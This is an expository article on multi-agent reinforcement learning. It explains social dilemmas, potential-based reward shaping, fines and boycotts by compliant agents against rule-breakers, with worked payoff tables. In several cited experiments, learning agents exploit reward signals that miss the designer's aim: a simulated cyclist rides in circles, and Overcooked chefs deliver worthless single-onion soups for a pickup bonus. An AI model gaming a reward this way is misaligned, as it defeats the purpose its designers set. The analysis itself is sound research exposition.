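# Changing agents' rewards instead of their policies in decentralised multi-agent learning

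## Who controls what when each agent learns for itself

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes some of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. A company that builds all the agents can train them together and decide what each one does. Nobody can do this when the agents belong to different owners, but someone may still be able to change the reward for a given kind of behaviour and let the agents learn how to respond.

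In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) simulated an orchard where five agents pick apples from the same trees. A tree dies if agents collect more than five of its apples, so a regulation forbids any agent to collect more than three at a time. An agent that ignores the regulation gets more apples, at least for a while. Sun and colleagues call an agent "compliant" if it follows every regulation and "defective" if it breaks at least one, though a defective agent may be working as designed.

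### The orchard as a game

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In the orchard, a policy might be to walk to the nearest tree and stop picking at three apples. The standard model for several such agents is the Markov game, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes as play that unfolds over a sequence of states. A state in the orchard is the position of every tree and picker and the number of apples left. All agents act at the same time, and the state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the partially observable version, which fits an orchard better, each agent sees only its own surroundings.

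An agent learns to make its return large, which is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Its expected return from a starting state $s_0$ is

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r_i(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward agent $i$ gets at step $t$, when the state is $s_t$ and the agents together take the actions $a_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The small $\pi$ on the left stands for the policies of all the agents together, because one picker's return depends on what the others do. The best policy for that picker therefore depends on the others' policies.

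Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. A game with two pickers and two policies is enough to show why an equilibrium can be a bad place to end up. The payoffs are those of a standard prisoner's dilemma, with A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B overpicks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
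| **A overpicks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by overpicking and 3 by holding back. If B overpicks, A gets 1 by overpicking and 0 by holding back. Overpicking gives A more in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both overpick and get 1 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, though both would get 3 if they both held back. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all would do better if all cooperated, is called a social dilemma.

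Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a slightly wider definition, which requires at least one of two motives for defecting. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with it (4 against 3 in the table), and fear when defecting against a defector yields more than being its victim (1 against 0). Where fear is the only motive, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the agents mainly need some reason to expect it of each other. In the orchard table greed is present too, so the rewards themselves have to change, because a picker that was certain of its neighbour's restraint would still earn more by overpicking. A penalty of 1.5 on overpicking would turn the 4 into 2.5 and the 1 into −0.5, making restraint the better choice whatever the neighbour did.

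A table like this treats cooperation as a single act, though it is usually a pattern of behaviour over many steps. Whether an agent picking apples is cooperating or defecting may depend on how fast it picks over a thousand steps, for example. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents earn 1 for each apple, apples grow back after a delay, and either agent can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Agents learned to fire often if they trained where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often if they trained where apples were plentiful. Firing earns nothing, so they learned this aggression from the rewards for apples. The researchers then played policies of both kinds against each other and averaged the results, which gave a payoff table with the structure of a prisoner's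 dilemma.

### Why nobody can give the order

Whether someone can instruct the pickers directly depends on how the pickers learn. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, a single policy receives all the information and outputs every agent's action. In the second, one party trains the agents together in a simulator, with access to all their states and actions, and each agent then acts on its own observations. In the third, fully decentralised learning, each agent learns from its own observations and rewards, with no training coordinator.

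The middle arrangement looks decentralised once the agents are running, but control is centralised because whoever trains the agents also sets their rewards. A firm that owned all five pickers could reward each for the whole orchard's harvest, which would largely remove the dilemma between them. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) lists settings where agents often decide without a coordinator, including urban traffic control and economies of rational decision-makers.

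Yorulmaz and colleagues study the extreme case, in which players have no communication channel and cannot see one another's policies, losses or estimates of future value. Each player updates its policy from its own feedback and treats the others as part of the environment. As the others learn, that environment appears to keep changing.

Separate control is different from separate information, but the literature often conflates the two. Sun and colleagues describe agents that decide in complete isolation and do not know one another's actions, yet their remedy assumes that agents can observe how many apples the others have collected. Their setting is decentralised in the sense that matters most here, since no one can force an agent to adopt a strategy, but its agents can observe considerably more than those Yorulmaz and colleagues analyse. The assumption might hold in a real orchard, where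 baskets are visible, but it would be harder to defend in a market where firms keep their books private.

Organisations are starting to meet this problem outside simulations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government dated 10 August 2026, sorts deployments of AI agents by the governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can set rules for all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, and each controls only its own. Open environments have no common authority. Once a system crosses organisational boundaries, no participant can inspect the design, settings or running state of another participant's agent.

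Reid and colleagues expect the orchard's failure, among others, to occur there. Agents that manage energy systems might each draw on the same reservoir for a sensible purpose and together exhaust it. They argue that voluntary restraint does not solve this, because competitors will soon out-extract any organisation that configures its agents to take less. Their evidence for this kind of depletion comes from simulated fisheries and pastures, in which language models with neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly. In mid-2026 they found that few organisations yet connected agents to one another deliberately, and in several of their commercial examples, such as automated negotiation with Walmart's suppliers, the other side was still a person.

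These agents also get their behaviour differently from the orchard's agents. A model developer trains the language model and the deploying organisation steers it with instructions, so the agent's owner may have little say over its training reward.

Such agents also fail for reasons other than separate ownership. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave between four and sixteen simulated researchers a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. When one agent running Claude Opus 5 served every user, the group achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, the group achieved 30%. Much of this drop came from a failure to coordinate rather than from divided interests. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to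 10% in teams of sixteen.

In the same study's clinic scenarios, where each patient's agent tried to book an urgent appointment, better instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, without changing any agent's rewards. Changing rewards helps when agents gain by breaking a rule, but would do little when they stand idle or misunderstand one another. However, the instructions went to every agent, which requires an experimenter with access to all of them.

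Research on norms for software agents distinguishes two ways to enforce a rule on agents that would rather not follow it. Regimentation makes the violation impossible, as when an authority closes a road. A sanction leaves the violation possible but penalises it, as a traffic fine does. In the orchard, a gate that locked once a picker held three apples would be regimentation. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that this kind of control requires someone who can program the agent directly or put up a physical barrier. The gate would also stop a picker who had a good reason to break the rule, as a driver might when speeding in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) counts the agents' loss of autonomy as another drawback.

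Sanctions require less, but somebody still has to notice the violation and be able to make the violator worse off. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) counts positive reactions as sanctions too, so a bonus for pickers who keep to three apples would qualify, and a violator would lose out by not receiving it. Sun and colleagues' orchard has no authority that can edit the agents, rebuild the environment or punish anyone, so neither gates nor official fines are possible. That leaves the other pickers, whose actions affect how many apples a violator finds.

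### What the owner receives and what the agent maximises

"Reward" has so far referred to two quantities that can differ. An agent's payoff is what it receives from the environment, such as apples or money, and its owner relies on this payoff. Its training reward is the number that its learning algorithm maximises. The owner often sets the two equal, but the mathematics does not require it. Sun and colleagues use the term "mental-reward" for a training reward that differs from the agent's payoff.

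Inequity aversion shows the gap in numbers. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use it as one of their base methods: it deducts from an agent's reward a fraction of any difference between its own recent rewards and those of others. Suppose picker A has a training reward of this sort, with a fraction of one half whenever A is ahead. If A overpicks while B holds back, A's payoff is 4 and B's is 0, so A's training reward is 4 minus half the difference, which is 2. If both hold back, A's payoff and training reward are both 3. A therefore learns restraint towards a restrained neighbour. Its owner, meanwhile, takes home three apples where four were available. (The method also needs A to know what B received, and Demir and colleagues object that agents often cannot see this.)

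A selfish owner can earn more by training its agent on a reward that differs from the owner's own payoff, as Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) showed in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. In one of their examples, two firms make the same product, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. Each firm leaves its output to a learning agent and tells that agent what production costs. If both firms tell the truth, each agent settles on an output of 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent produces 1/4, more than is sensible at the true cost, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The first firm's real profit rises to 1/32.

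The rival's agent changed its behaviour because another agent was maximising a different reward, which changed the rival agent's circumstances. Nobody altered the rival's agent or its training reward. A boycott of rule-breakers works the same way. When both firms misstate their costs, however, they end up declaring costs of 2/5 and earning 1/50 each, less than they would have earned by being honest. Kolumbus and Nisan proved their results for simple games in which the learners' average play settles at a known equilibrium and every agent sees what the others did, so the size of the effect in a messier environment is an open question.

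### Three places to change a reward

Suppose one picker keeps taking five apples and the others want it to stop. They cannot rewrite its policy, but there are three places where they can look for a reward to change, and each requires the agreement of different people.

One option is to change the violator's payoff. A fine, a tax on each apple beyond the third, or a bonus for keeping within the limit would work. The violator's owner need not approve, but somebody must control the apples or the money. That could be a planner, an outside party that can add payments or fines without choosing anyone's actions. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that shared infrastructure should price or ration a common resource, on terms that organisations accept when they join.

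Other agents could also change a learner's payoffs, at their own expense. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) reports that self-interested owners often gain by having their agents pay other learners, and that in a broad class of games such payments leave every player better off. In auctions, however, the payments led to collusion and left the auctioneer with little revenue, so those who pay a learner may not want it to keep good rules. A change in payoff also alters a violator's behaviour only if its learning algorithm takes the change into account. If an owner left fines out of the training reward, its agent would go on overpicking and the owner would go on paying the fines.

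Another place to intervene, and the tidiest, is the violator's own training reward. An agent trained with inequity aversion, or with a rule under which apples lose their value to an agent that has just eaten several, would learn restraint without anyone having to police it. But this requires the consent of the violator's owner, who sets that reward in private and may have the least reason to change it. Sun and colleagues point out that stronger agents have no incentive to adopt such diminishing rewards, because they would collect less. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether an owner had made a promised change.

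Sun and colleagues propose changing the compliant agents' training reward, so that each maximises its own apples minus a multiple of what detected defectors are seen to collect. This gives a compliant agent a reason to reach the violator's next tree first, even if another tree would have suited it better. The violator then finds fewer apples. Its owner still chooses its training reward, and if that reward follows its payoff, the violator can learn that overpicking no longer benefits it. The scheme requires the compliant agents' owners to accept a training reward that no longer matches their payoff and may reduce their own harvest. It does not require the violator's owner to agree, or an authority with power over the apples. Brafman and Tennenholtz had earlier made a similar distinction between agents that a designer can control and agents it cannot.

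Agreement determines who may change a training reward, but it does not guarantee that the change will affect behaviour. For example, potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward at every step but leaves the game's equilibria unchanged.

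## Which changes of reward alter what agents do

Designers use potential-based shaping to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before earning it, so a designer might add small rewards for progress. But these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

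Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can be added without changing the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, illustrates the problem with a short road on which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Riding back and forth then gains 1 per round trip, so a rider that values later rewards as much as present ones does best by never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the bonus.

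### How a potential cancels out

Ng and colleagues' general version gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To see what this does to the agent's return, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting each one:

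$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The designer removes the last term by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode can finish. If the episode never finishes, discounting shrinks that term towards zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and a nearly best one falls short of it by only as much as before.

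This makes potential-based shaping useless as a deterrent. Suppose a picker's owner wants it to spare the orchard's trees, and uses a potential of 10 for each living tree with $\gamma=0.99$. Killing a tree lowers the picker's reward at that step by 9.9 compared with sparing it. But each living tree lowers its reward by 0.1 per step, because $0.99\times10-10=-0.1$, and a dead tree does not. Avoiding that 0.1 loss at every later step has a discounted value of exactly 9.9, which cancels the penalty.

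A bonus without this structure can prevent learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and rewarded it for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. It learned the task in none of 20 runs and moved in loops in almost every test episode. When they used the same distance as a potential, it learned the task in 17 of 20 runs.

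### The same guarantee for several agents

In a game, each agent can have its own potential $\Phi_i$. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and shaping shifts the return of all its policies by the same amount. Shaping therefore does not change agent $i$'s best responses or the Nash equilibria, in which every agent plays a best response.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, first extended the guarantee to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it by a different route for games in which one agent's gain need not be another's loss. They showed that the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic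 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the potentials can change during training and still cancel, as long as a state's potential has the same value when the agent arrives there and when it leaves.

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. A shaping term that does not have the potential-based form changes the equilibria in some game, but it need not do so in every game. In their three-state example, player 1 can go from the first state straight to the third or make a detour through the second, and the other players cannot affect the route. If the direct route has a reward of 1 and the detour has none, a shaping term that adds 2 more to the detour than to the direct route makes the detour player 1's best choice. A potential-based term could not do this, since it adds the same discounted total to both routes. If the reward for the direct route were 5, the same shaping term would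 not change player 1's choice.

Ng and colleagues qualify the single-agent result in the same way. They say that added rewards that are not potential-based may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A designer who knows the task can make those assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, and potential-based shaping is only one kind. Potential-based shaping matters most when the designer does not know the game in advance.

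*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) relies on a different guarantee. It replaces a sparse reward with a denser one learned by ranking whole episodes. Abboud and Gal prove that, in deterministic environments, the new reward preserves each agent's best responses and the Nash equilibria if it ranks all possible episodes in the same order as the old one. This can fail when outcomes depend on chance. For example, an agent that maximises the square of its harvest instead of the harvest itself still prefers more apples to fewer. But it now prefers an even chance of ten apples or none to a certain six, because the average of 100 and 0 is 50, while the square of six is 36.

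### What a designer gives up

Under these guarantees, a game keeps the equilibria it already has. In the orchard, the existing equilibrium is the problem, because every picker overpicks. Getting a different equilibrium requires adding a reward term that is not potential-based, and then checking what else that term changes.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both players' rewards. With the payoffs from the orchard, if its neighbour B held back, picker A would get 6 for holding back and 4 for overpicking. If B overpicked, A would get 4 for holding back and 2 for overpicking. Mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán argues that a designer should report this as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve the old one. The result also depends on the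 payoffs. If a lone overpicker earned 7 instead of 4, A would get 7 for overpicking and 6 for holding back when B held back, so it would overpick again.

Side effects can be much less obvious than this. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs make soup together. The simulator's built-in shaping gives a chef a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if delivering it earns nothing. In one layout, only soups with three onions earned a reward on delivery. Agents trained with the built-in shaping delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none of the soups earned a delivery reward, and most contained a single onion.

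It also mattered which chef received the bonuses. A counter divides this kitchen, so one chef has to pass ingredients across to the other. The chefs' average score was 65.6 when they shared every bonus equally, but only 0.4 when the same bonus went entirely to the chef who performed the rewarded action. In the second case, the chef who supplied the onions got no share of the reward for putting them in the pot, so they had little reason to keep passing them.

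Urgun and Gungor address this by measuring a reward's incentives directly. In Overcooked, they replay recorded situations and compare a chef's reward for acting with its reward for standing still. A language model then uses the results to rewrite the reward. Its first attempt penalised the worthless soups, and the chefs then delivered nothing. When it also shared the credit for adding ingredients, the score in that trial rose to 110.7. The final version averaged 87.2 over five new training runs. The method needs a team score for judging the result and one designer who sets both chefs' rewards, but pickers with different owners have neither.

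### An agent has to influence what its reward depends on

A term can lack the potential-based form and still change nothing. Take a one-shot game, in which each agent acts once, and let $u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s reward when it takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. Now add a term $h_i(a_{-i})$ that depends only on what the others do. The advantage of action $a_i$ over an alternative $a_i'$ is

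$$\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})+h_i(a_{-i})\right]-\left[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})+h_i(a_{-i})\right]=u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})$$

The added term cancels, so the agent's best response stays the same however large the term is. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls two games "strategically equivalent" if they differ only by terms of this kind, and credits Morris and Ui (2004) with proving that such games have the same Nash equilibria. Such terms may not affect learning either. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that the learning process it analyses runs identically in strategically equivalent games.

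These terms can still change how good an outcome looks. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) points out that two games that differ only in these terms can have the same equilibria but differ greatly in how efficient those equilibria are. In the orchard, for example, suppose each picker's training reward falls by 3 whenever its neighbour holds back. Mutual restraint now gives each picker 0, and mutual overpicking gives each 1. The dilemma no longer appears in the training rewards, but the pickers overpick as before and the trees still die.

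Penalising a compliant agent for a defector's success changes that agent's behaviour only if it can affect the success. The boycott that Sun and colleagues propose, for example, penalises compliant pickers for the apples that detected defectors collect. A compliant picker that cannot reach any of the defectors' trees would receive a lower training reward but go on picking as before.

A game with many steps needs a more general condition, because a picker that empties a tree now can change where the others go later. A term that depends only on the others' actions may therefore still depend indirectly on the picker's behaviour. An agent's best responses are unchanged if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, the expected discounted total of the added term does not depend on the agent's own policy. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because its total is always $-\Phi_i(s_0)$.

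### Fines in a prisoner's dilemma

Influence is necessary, but the effect must also be large enough. In the orchard prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by overpicking, whatever B does. The table shows A's training reward under three changes.

| Change to A's training reward | If B holds back, A gets | If B overpicks, A gets | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 for holding back, 4 for overpicking | 0 for holding back, 1 for overpicking | Overpick |
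| Minus 2 if B overpicks | 3 or 4 | −2 or −1 | Overpick |
| Minus 0.5 if A overpicks | 3 or 3.5 | 0 or 0.5 | Overpick |
| Minus 1.5 if A overpicks | 3 or 2.5 | 0 or −0.5 | Hold back |

The charge of 2 for B's overpicking is the largest in the table, but it does not change A's best choice because A cannot avoid it. The fine of 0.5 depends on A's own action and reduces the gain from overpicking to 0.5, so overpicking is still the better choice. A fine above 1 makes restraint better in both columns. If both pickers face such a fine, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and neither pays a fine there. A fine above 1 can still fail if it is applied unreliably. If A expects to pay 1.5 only half the time, the average fine is 0.75, which is too little.

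Suppose instead that A's training reward falls by the whole of B's payoff whenever B overpicks. A can change the size of this penalty, because B gets 4 if A holds back and only 1 if A overpicks too. When B overpicks, A's training reward is therefore −4 for holding back and 0 for overpicking, so A's gain from overpicking rises from 1 to 4. In this small game, A can hurt a rule-breaker only by breaking the rule as well. A real orchard has many trees, so a picker who follows the rule could instead get to the rule-breaker's next tree first.

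### Learners may not reach the new equilibrium

With a fine of 1.5, restraint is best whatever the neighbour does, so a learner that tries both actions should discover this quite easily. Learning is harder when the best choice depends on the neighbour. Suppose mutual overpicking gives each picker 2 instead of 1, with the other payoffs as before. A picker now gains 1 by overpicking if the neighbour is restrained and 2 if the neighbour overpicks. A fine of 1.2 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, in which each gets 3, but mutual overpicking remains one too, in which each gets only 0.8 after the fine. Restraint is better for a picker only if the neighbour is restrained more than 80% of the time.

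Garrido-Merchán calculated what happens in a similar game, the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. The hunters take turns to reconsider, and each usually picks the better reply to what the other is doing but sometimes makes a mistake. When mistakes are rare, they spend more than 99.9% of their time both hunting hares, because that choice is safer if the other hunter makes a mistake. Under the same learning rule, pickers with a fine of 1.2 would mostly overpick, and the fine would have to exceed 1.5 for them to mostly show restraint. Garrido-Merchán draws the same lesson for independent learners in general, but the calculation covers only one simple learning rule.

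Shaping that doesn't change the equilibria can still affect which one learners reach, as Devlin and Kudenko acknowledged. Even a single agent can learn very differently under two rewards with the same best policy. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, the agent had to find a gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest safe path helped it learn faster, but one based on straight-line distance did not, and raised the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava from 22.5% to 53.3%.

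The researchers had predicted more deaths, because the potential is negative everywhere except where an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives a reward of about 0.5 immediately, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. This difference disappears over a whole episode, but an agent that has barely begun to learn cannot yet take that into account. Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed, for reasons the researchers could not explain. In a grid with a wall instead of lava and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs never learned, though all 10 succeeded without shaping.

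This is harder when several agents learn at once. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) tested whether agents could learn useful shaping for themselves. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each used a small neural network to learn an extra reward from its own observations, with no guarantee that this reward would be potential-based. Akella compared these agents with ordinary independent learners and with agents whose training used a shared evaluator that saw the whole environment. Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes, with three random seeds.

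The agents with the shared evaluator scored 1.92 on average, the independent learners −23.19, and the agents with learned shaping −24.20. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. The agents with learned shaping scored slightly lower and covered slightly fewer landmarks than the independent learners, although Akella calls the shaping a slight improvement.

Akella proposes three causes. Each agent's circumstances keep changing as the others learn, no agent can easily tell how much its own action contributed to the result, and a reward based on local observations may not match what the team needs. The experiment did not test these causes separately. The scores are also hard to interpret. The task's own reward is never positive, so the positive score appears to include bonuses, and the agents that earned it covered the fewest landmarks. One task and one design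 of shaping network are far too little evidence to establish the "fundamental limitations" in the title.

The task was also fully cooperative, so no agent could gain by breaking a rule. Akella's agents struggled to work out how to help one another, whereas an agent that overpicks in the orchard has found a policy that increases its own reward.

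## The case for a boycott by the compliant majority

An agent will keep overpicking for as long as it gains from doing so. But if most pickers keep to the limit, they may be able to reduce an overpicker's harvest to less than it would collect by complying.

A version of this idea dates from 1996, when Brafman and Tennenholtz asked in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* how the designer of some of a system's agents could use them to influence the rest.

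### Punishers in a warehouse

Their example is a warehouse where robots from several companies collect equipment. The warehouse's designer builds the maintenance robots and sets rules for everyone, including a requirement to return each tool to its storage place. This works until a new company, wanting better performance, builds a robot that drops tools wherever it finishes with them. This saves the robot time but makes other robots fail at their tasks. The designer cannot reprogram the new robot, but can program the maintenance robots to treat it differently.

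In the model, agents meet in random pairs, over and over, and each pair plays this game:

| | Other agent obeys | Other agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent obeys** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **Agent violates** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

If everyone obeys, each agent gets 2 per meeting. When a violator meets an obedient agent, the violator gets 10 and the obedient agent loses 10. The designer therefore makes some agents punishers, which obey when they meet law-abiding agents but play the violating action against a known violator. Against a punisher, a violator gets −5 if it violates and −10 if it obeys.

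Suppose a share $q$ of the agents that a violator might meet are punishers, and the rest obey whatever happens. The violator's average payoff per meeting is

$$10(1-q)-5q=10-15q$$

A violator would get 2 by obeying, so violating is worse than obeying when $10-15q<2$, or when $q$ exceeds 8/15, just over half. Brafman and Tennenholtz express the same condition as a ratio, with more than eight punishers for every seven agents that merely obey. If a violator faces fifteen other agents, eight punishers reduce its average payoff to 2, the same as for obeying, and a ninth reduces it to 1.

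The same calculation works for other payoffs. Let $b$ be what a violator gets from an obedient agent, $w$ the most it can get from a punisher, and $e$ what it gets by obeying when everyone else does. Violating stops paying when

$$q>\frac{b-e}{b-w}$$

A harsher punishment lowers $w$, so fewer punishers are needed. If punishers could hold a violator's payoff to −30 instead of −5, one agent in five would be enough. To find the harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz solve a separate game in which the punisher's only aim is to minimise the violator's payoff.

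The share of punishers needed also depends on the rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a variant in which two agents that both obey the original rule get 0 each instead of 2. A rule that assigns the agents opposite actions, so that one gets 10 and the other loses 10, is then just as efficient, because the pair's total is also 0. Each agent averages 0 if the roles are assigned at random. But agents have less to gain by breaking this rule. The agent that gets 10 cannot do better, and the other can only improve from −10 to −5. Punishers would have to make up more than a third of the population under this rule, compared with more than two thirds under the original one.

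The designer hardwires the punishment and makes sure everyone knows about it. A rational company then never builds a violator, so the punishers never have to punish. This works only if punishers see violations or hear about them, violators act alone, and the designer controls a large part of the population.

Threats are also harder to use against a learning agent, since it may not know about the threat until it has been punished. Brafman and Tennenholtz studied this case separately, with a controlled "teacher" and a "student" that learns from its own payoffs. Sometimes the teacher has no influence. For example, if one action gives the student 5 or 6, depending on what the teacher does, and the other gives it 3 or −2, the student will learn the first action regardless.

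In a prisoner's dilemma the teacher can play tit-for-tat, copying the student's previous action, so that defecting lowers the student's payoff in the next round. Brafman and Tennenholtz tried this on several versions of the game and compared how well the student could expect to do over two rounds by cooperating and by defecting. Where defecting was better, the student almost always cooperated in fewer than 20% of rounds. Where cooperating was much better, it usually cooperated in more than 65%. When the difference was small, the comparison did not reliably predict what the student would learn. A punishment therefore has to be large enough, and come soon enough, to affect what the violator learns.

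The pressure may only need to be temporary. In another test, two agents moved a block, and each preferred the other to do the hard pushing. Two ordinary learners made 7,618 hard pushes between them in 10,000 rounds. With a teacher that always pushed gently, the total could reach at most 10,000, all from the student. A teacher that pushed gently for a well-chosen period and then started pushing hard too got considerably more from the pair, because the student had by then learned to push hard and mostly continued.

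### A remedy for greed that the strong can refuse

The warehouse rule concerns behaviour that others can see, but a rule can also specify how owners train their agents. *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a training reward that makes an agent less inclined to collect a resource when it has just collected a lot of it. The reward is meant for groups of unequal agents, such as cars in heavy traffic, where those with faster reactions might overtake so often that the others barely move.

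The method borrows from economics the idea that each further unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. An agent's payoff $R_t$ at step $t$ becomes the training reward

$$R'_t=R_t\times F(I_t),\qquad I_t=\sum_{k=1}^{W}R_{t-k}$$

Here $I_t$ is what the agent collected over the previous $W$ steps, and $F$ is a function that falls as $I_t$ rises. In the simplest version, $F$ is 1 up to a threshold and 0 above it. With a window of five steps and a threshold of two apples, an agent that has taken three apples in the last five steps still receives the next apple, but its training reward for that apple is 0, so it has little reason to hurry. A stricter version gives −1 at every step while the recent total is above the threshold.

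An agent can calculate this reward from its own record, without observing anyone else. Sun and colleagues tested the method in a small version of the apple game Gathering, in which the stronger agent could move twice as far per turn as the weaker one. When both used the shaping, the weaker agent collected more than before and the stronger one still collected the most, as the researchers intended. The shaping made little difference when apples were scarce, because the stronger agent rarely had enough to lose interest.

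Every agent is supposed to adopt this reward, but it hardly affects weak agents, which rarely collect apples fast enough to reach the threshold. The burden falls almost entirely on the owners of strong agents. In their 2019 proposal, Sun and colleagues add that refusing becomes more tempting as others accept, because restrained agents leave more apples for an unrestrained one. A strong agent's owner therefore does best by publicly supporting the rule without following it.

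### What the majority has to achieve

Sun and colleagues call this problem "regulation enforcement" and state it as a game. Each agent $i$ either complies, written $C_i$, or defects, written $D_i$. Let $x_{-i}$ stand for the choices of all the other agents, and $f_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff. There is a problem to solve if, even when most agents comply, some agent $i$ does better by defecting:

$$f_i(C_i,x_{-i})<f_i(D_i,x_{-i})$$

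The goal is to reverse this for every agent:

$$f_i(C_i,x_{-i})\ge f_i(D_i,x_{-i})\quad\text{for all } i$$

The payoffs in this condition are harvests. A compliant agent's training reward is left out because it is only a means of lowering what a defector collects.

The condition has to hold whenever at least $M$ per cent of the agents comply, and Sun and colleagues set $M$ to 80. In an orchard with five pickers, if four comply, the fifth must do at least as well by complying as by overpicking. Compliance by everyone is then a Nash equilibrium. The condition does not cover an orchard where most pickers defect, so overpicking by everyone may also be an equilibrium.

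Brafman and Tennenholtz could calculate their 8/15 from a known table of payoffs. Sun and colleagues assume a majority of 80% and do not work out the smallest majority that would be enough. Unlike in the warehouse, though, no designer has to supply special punishing agents, because the ordinary compliant agents, each trained by its own owner, do the punishing.

### Telling who has broken the rule

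Compliant agents can boycott a violator only if they know which agent it is. Sun and colleagues use a detector that labels an agent 1 for defective or 0 for compliant, based on its sequence of actions, rewards or both. A written rule is enough for the orchard's limit, because the detector only has to count the apples a picker takes at a time.

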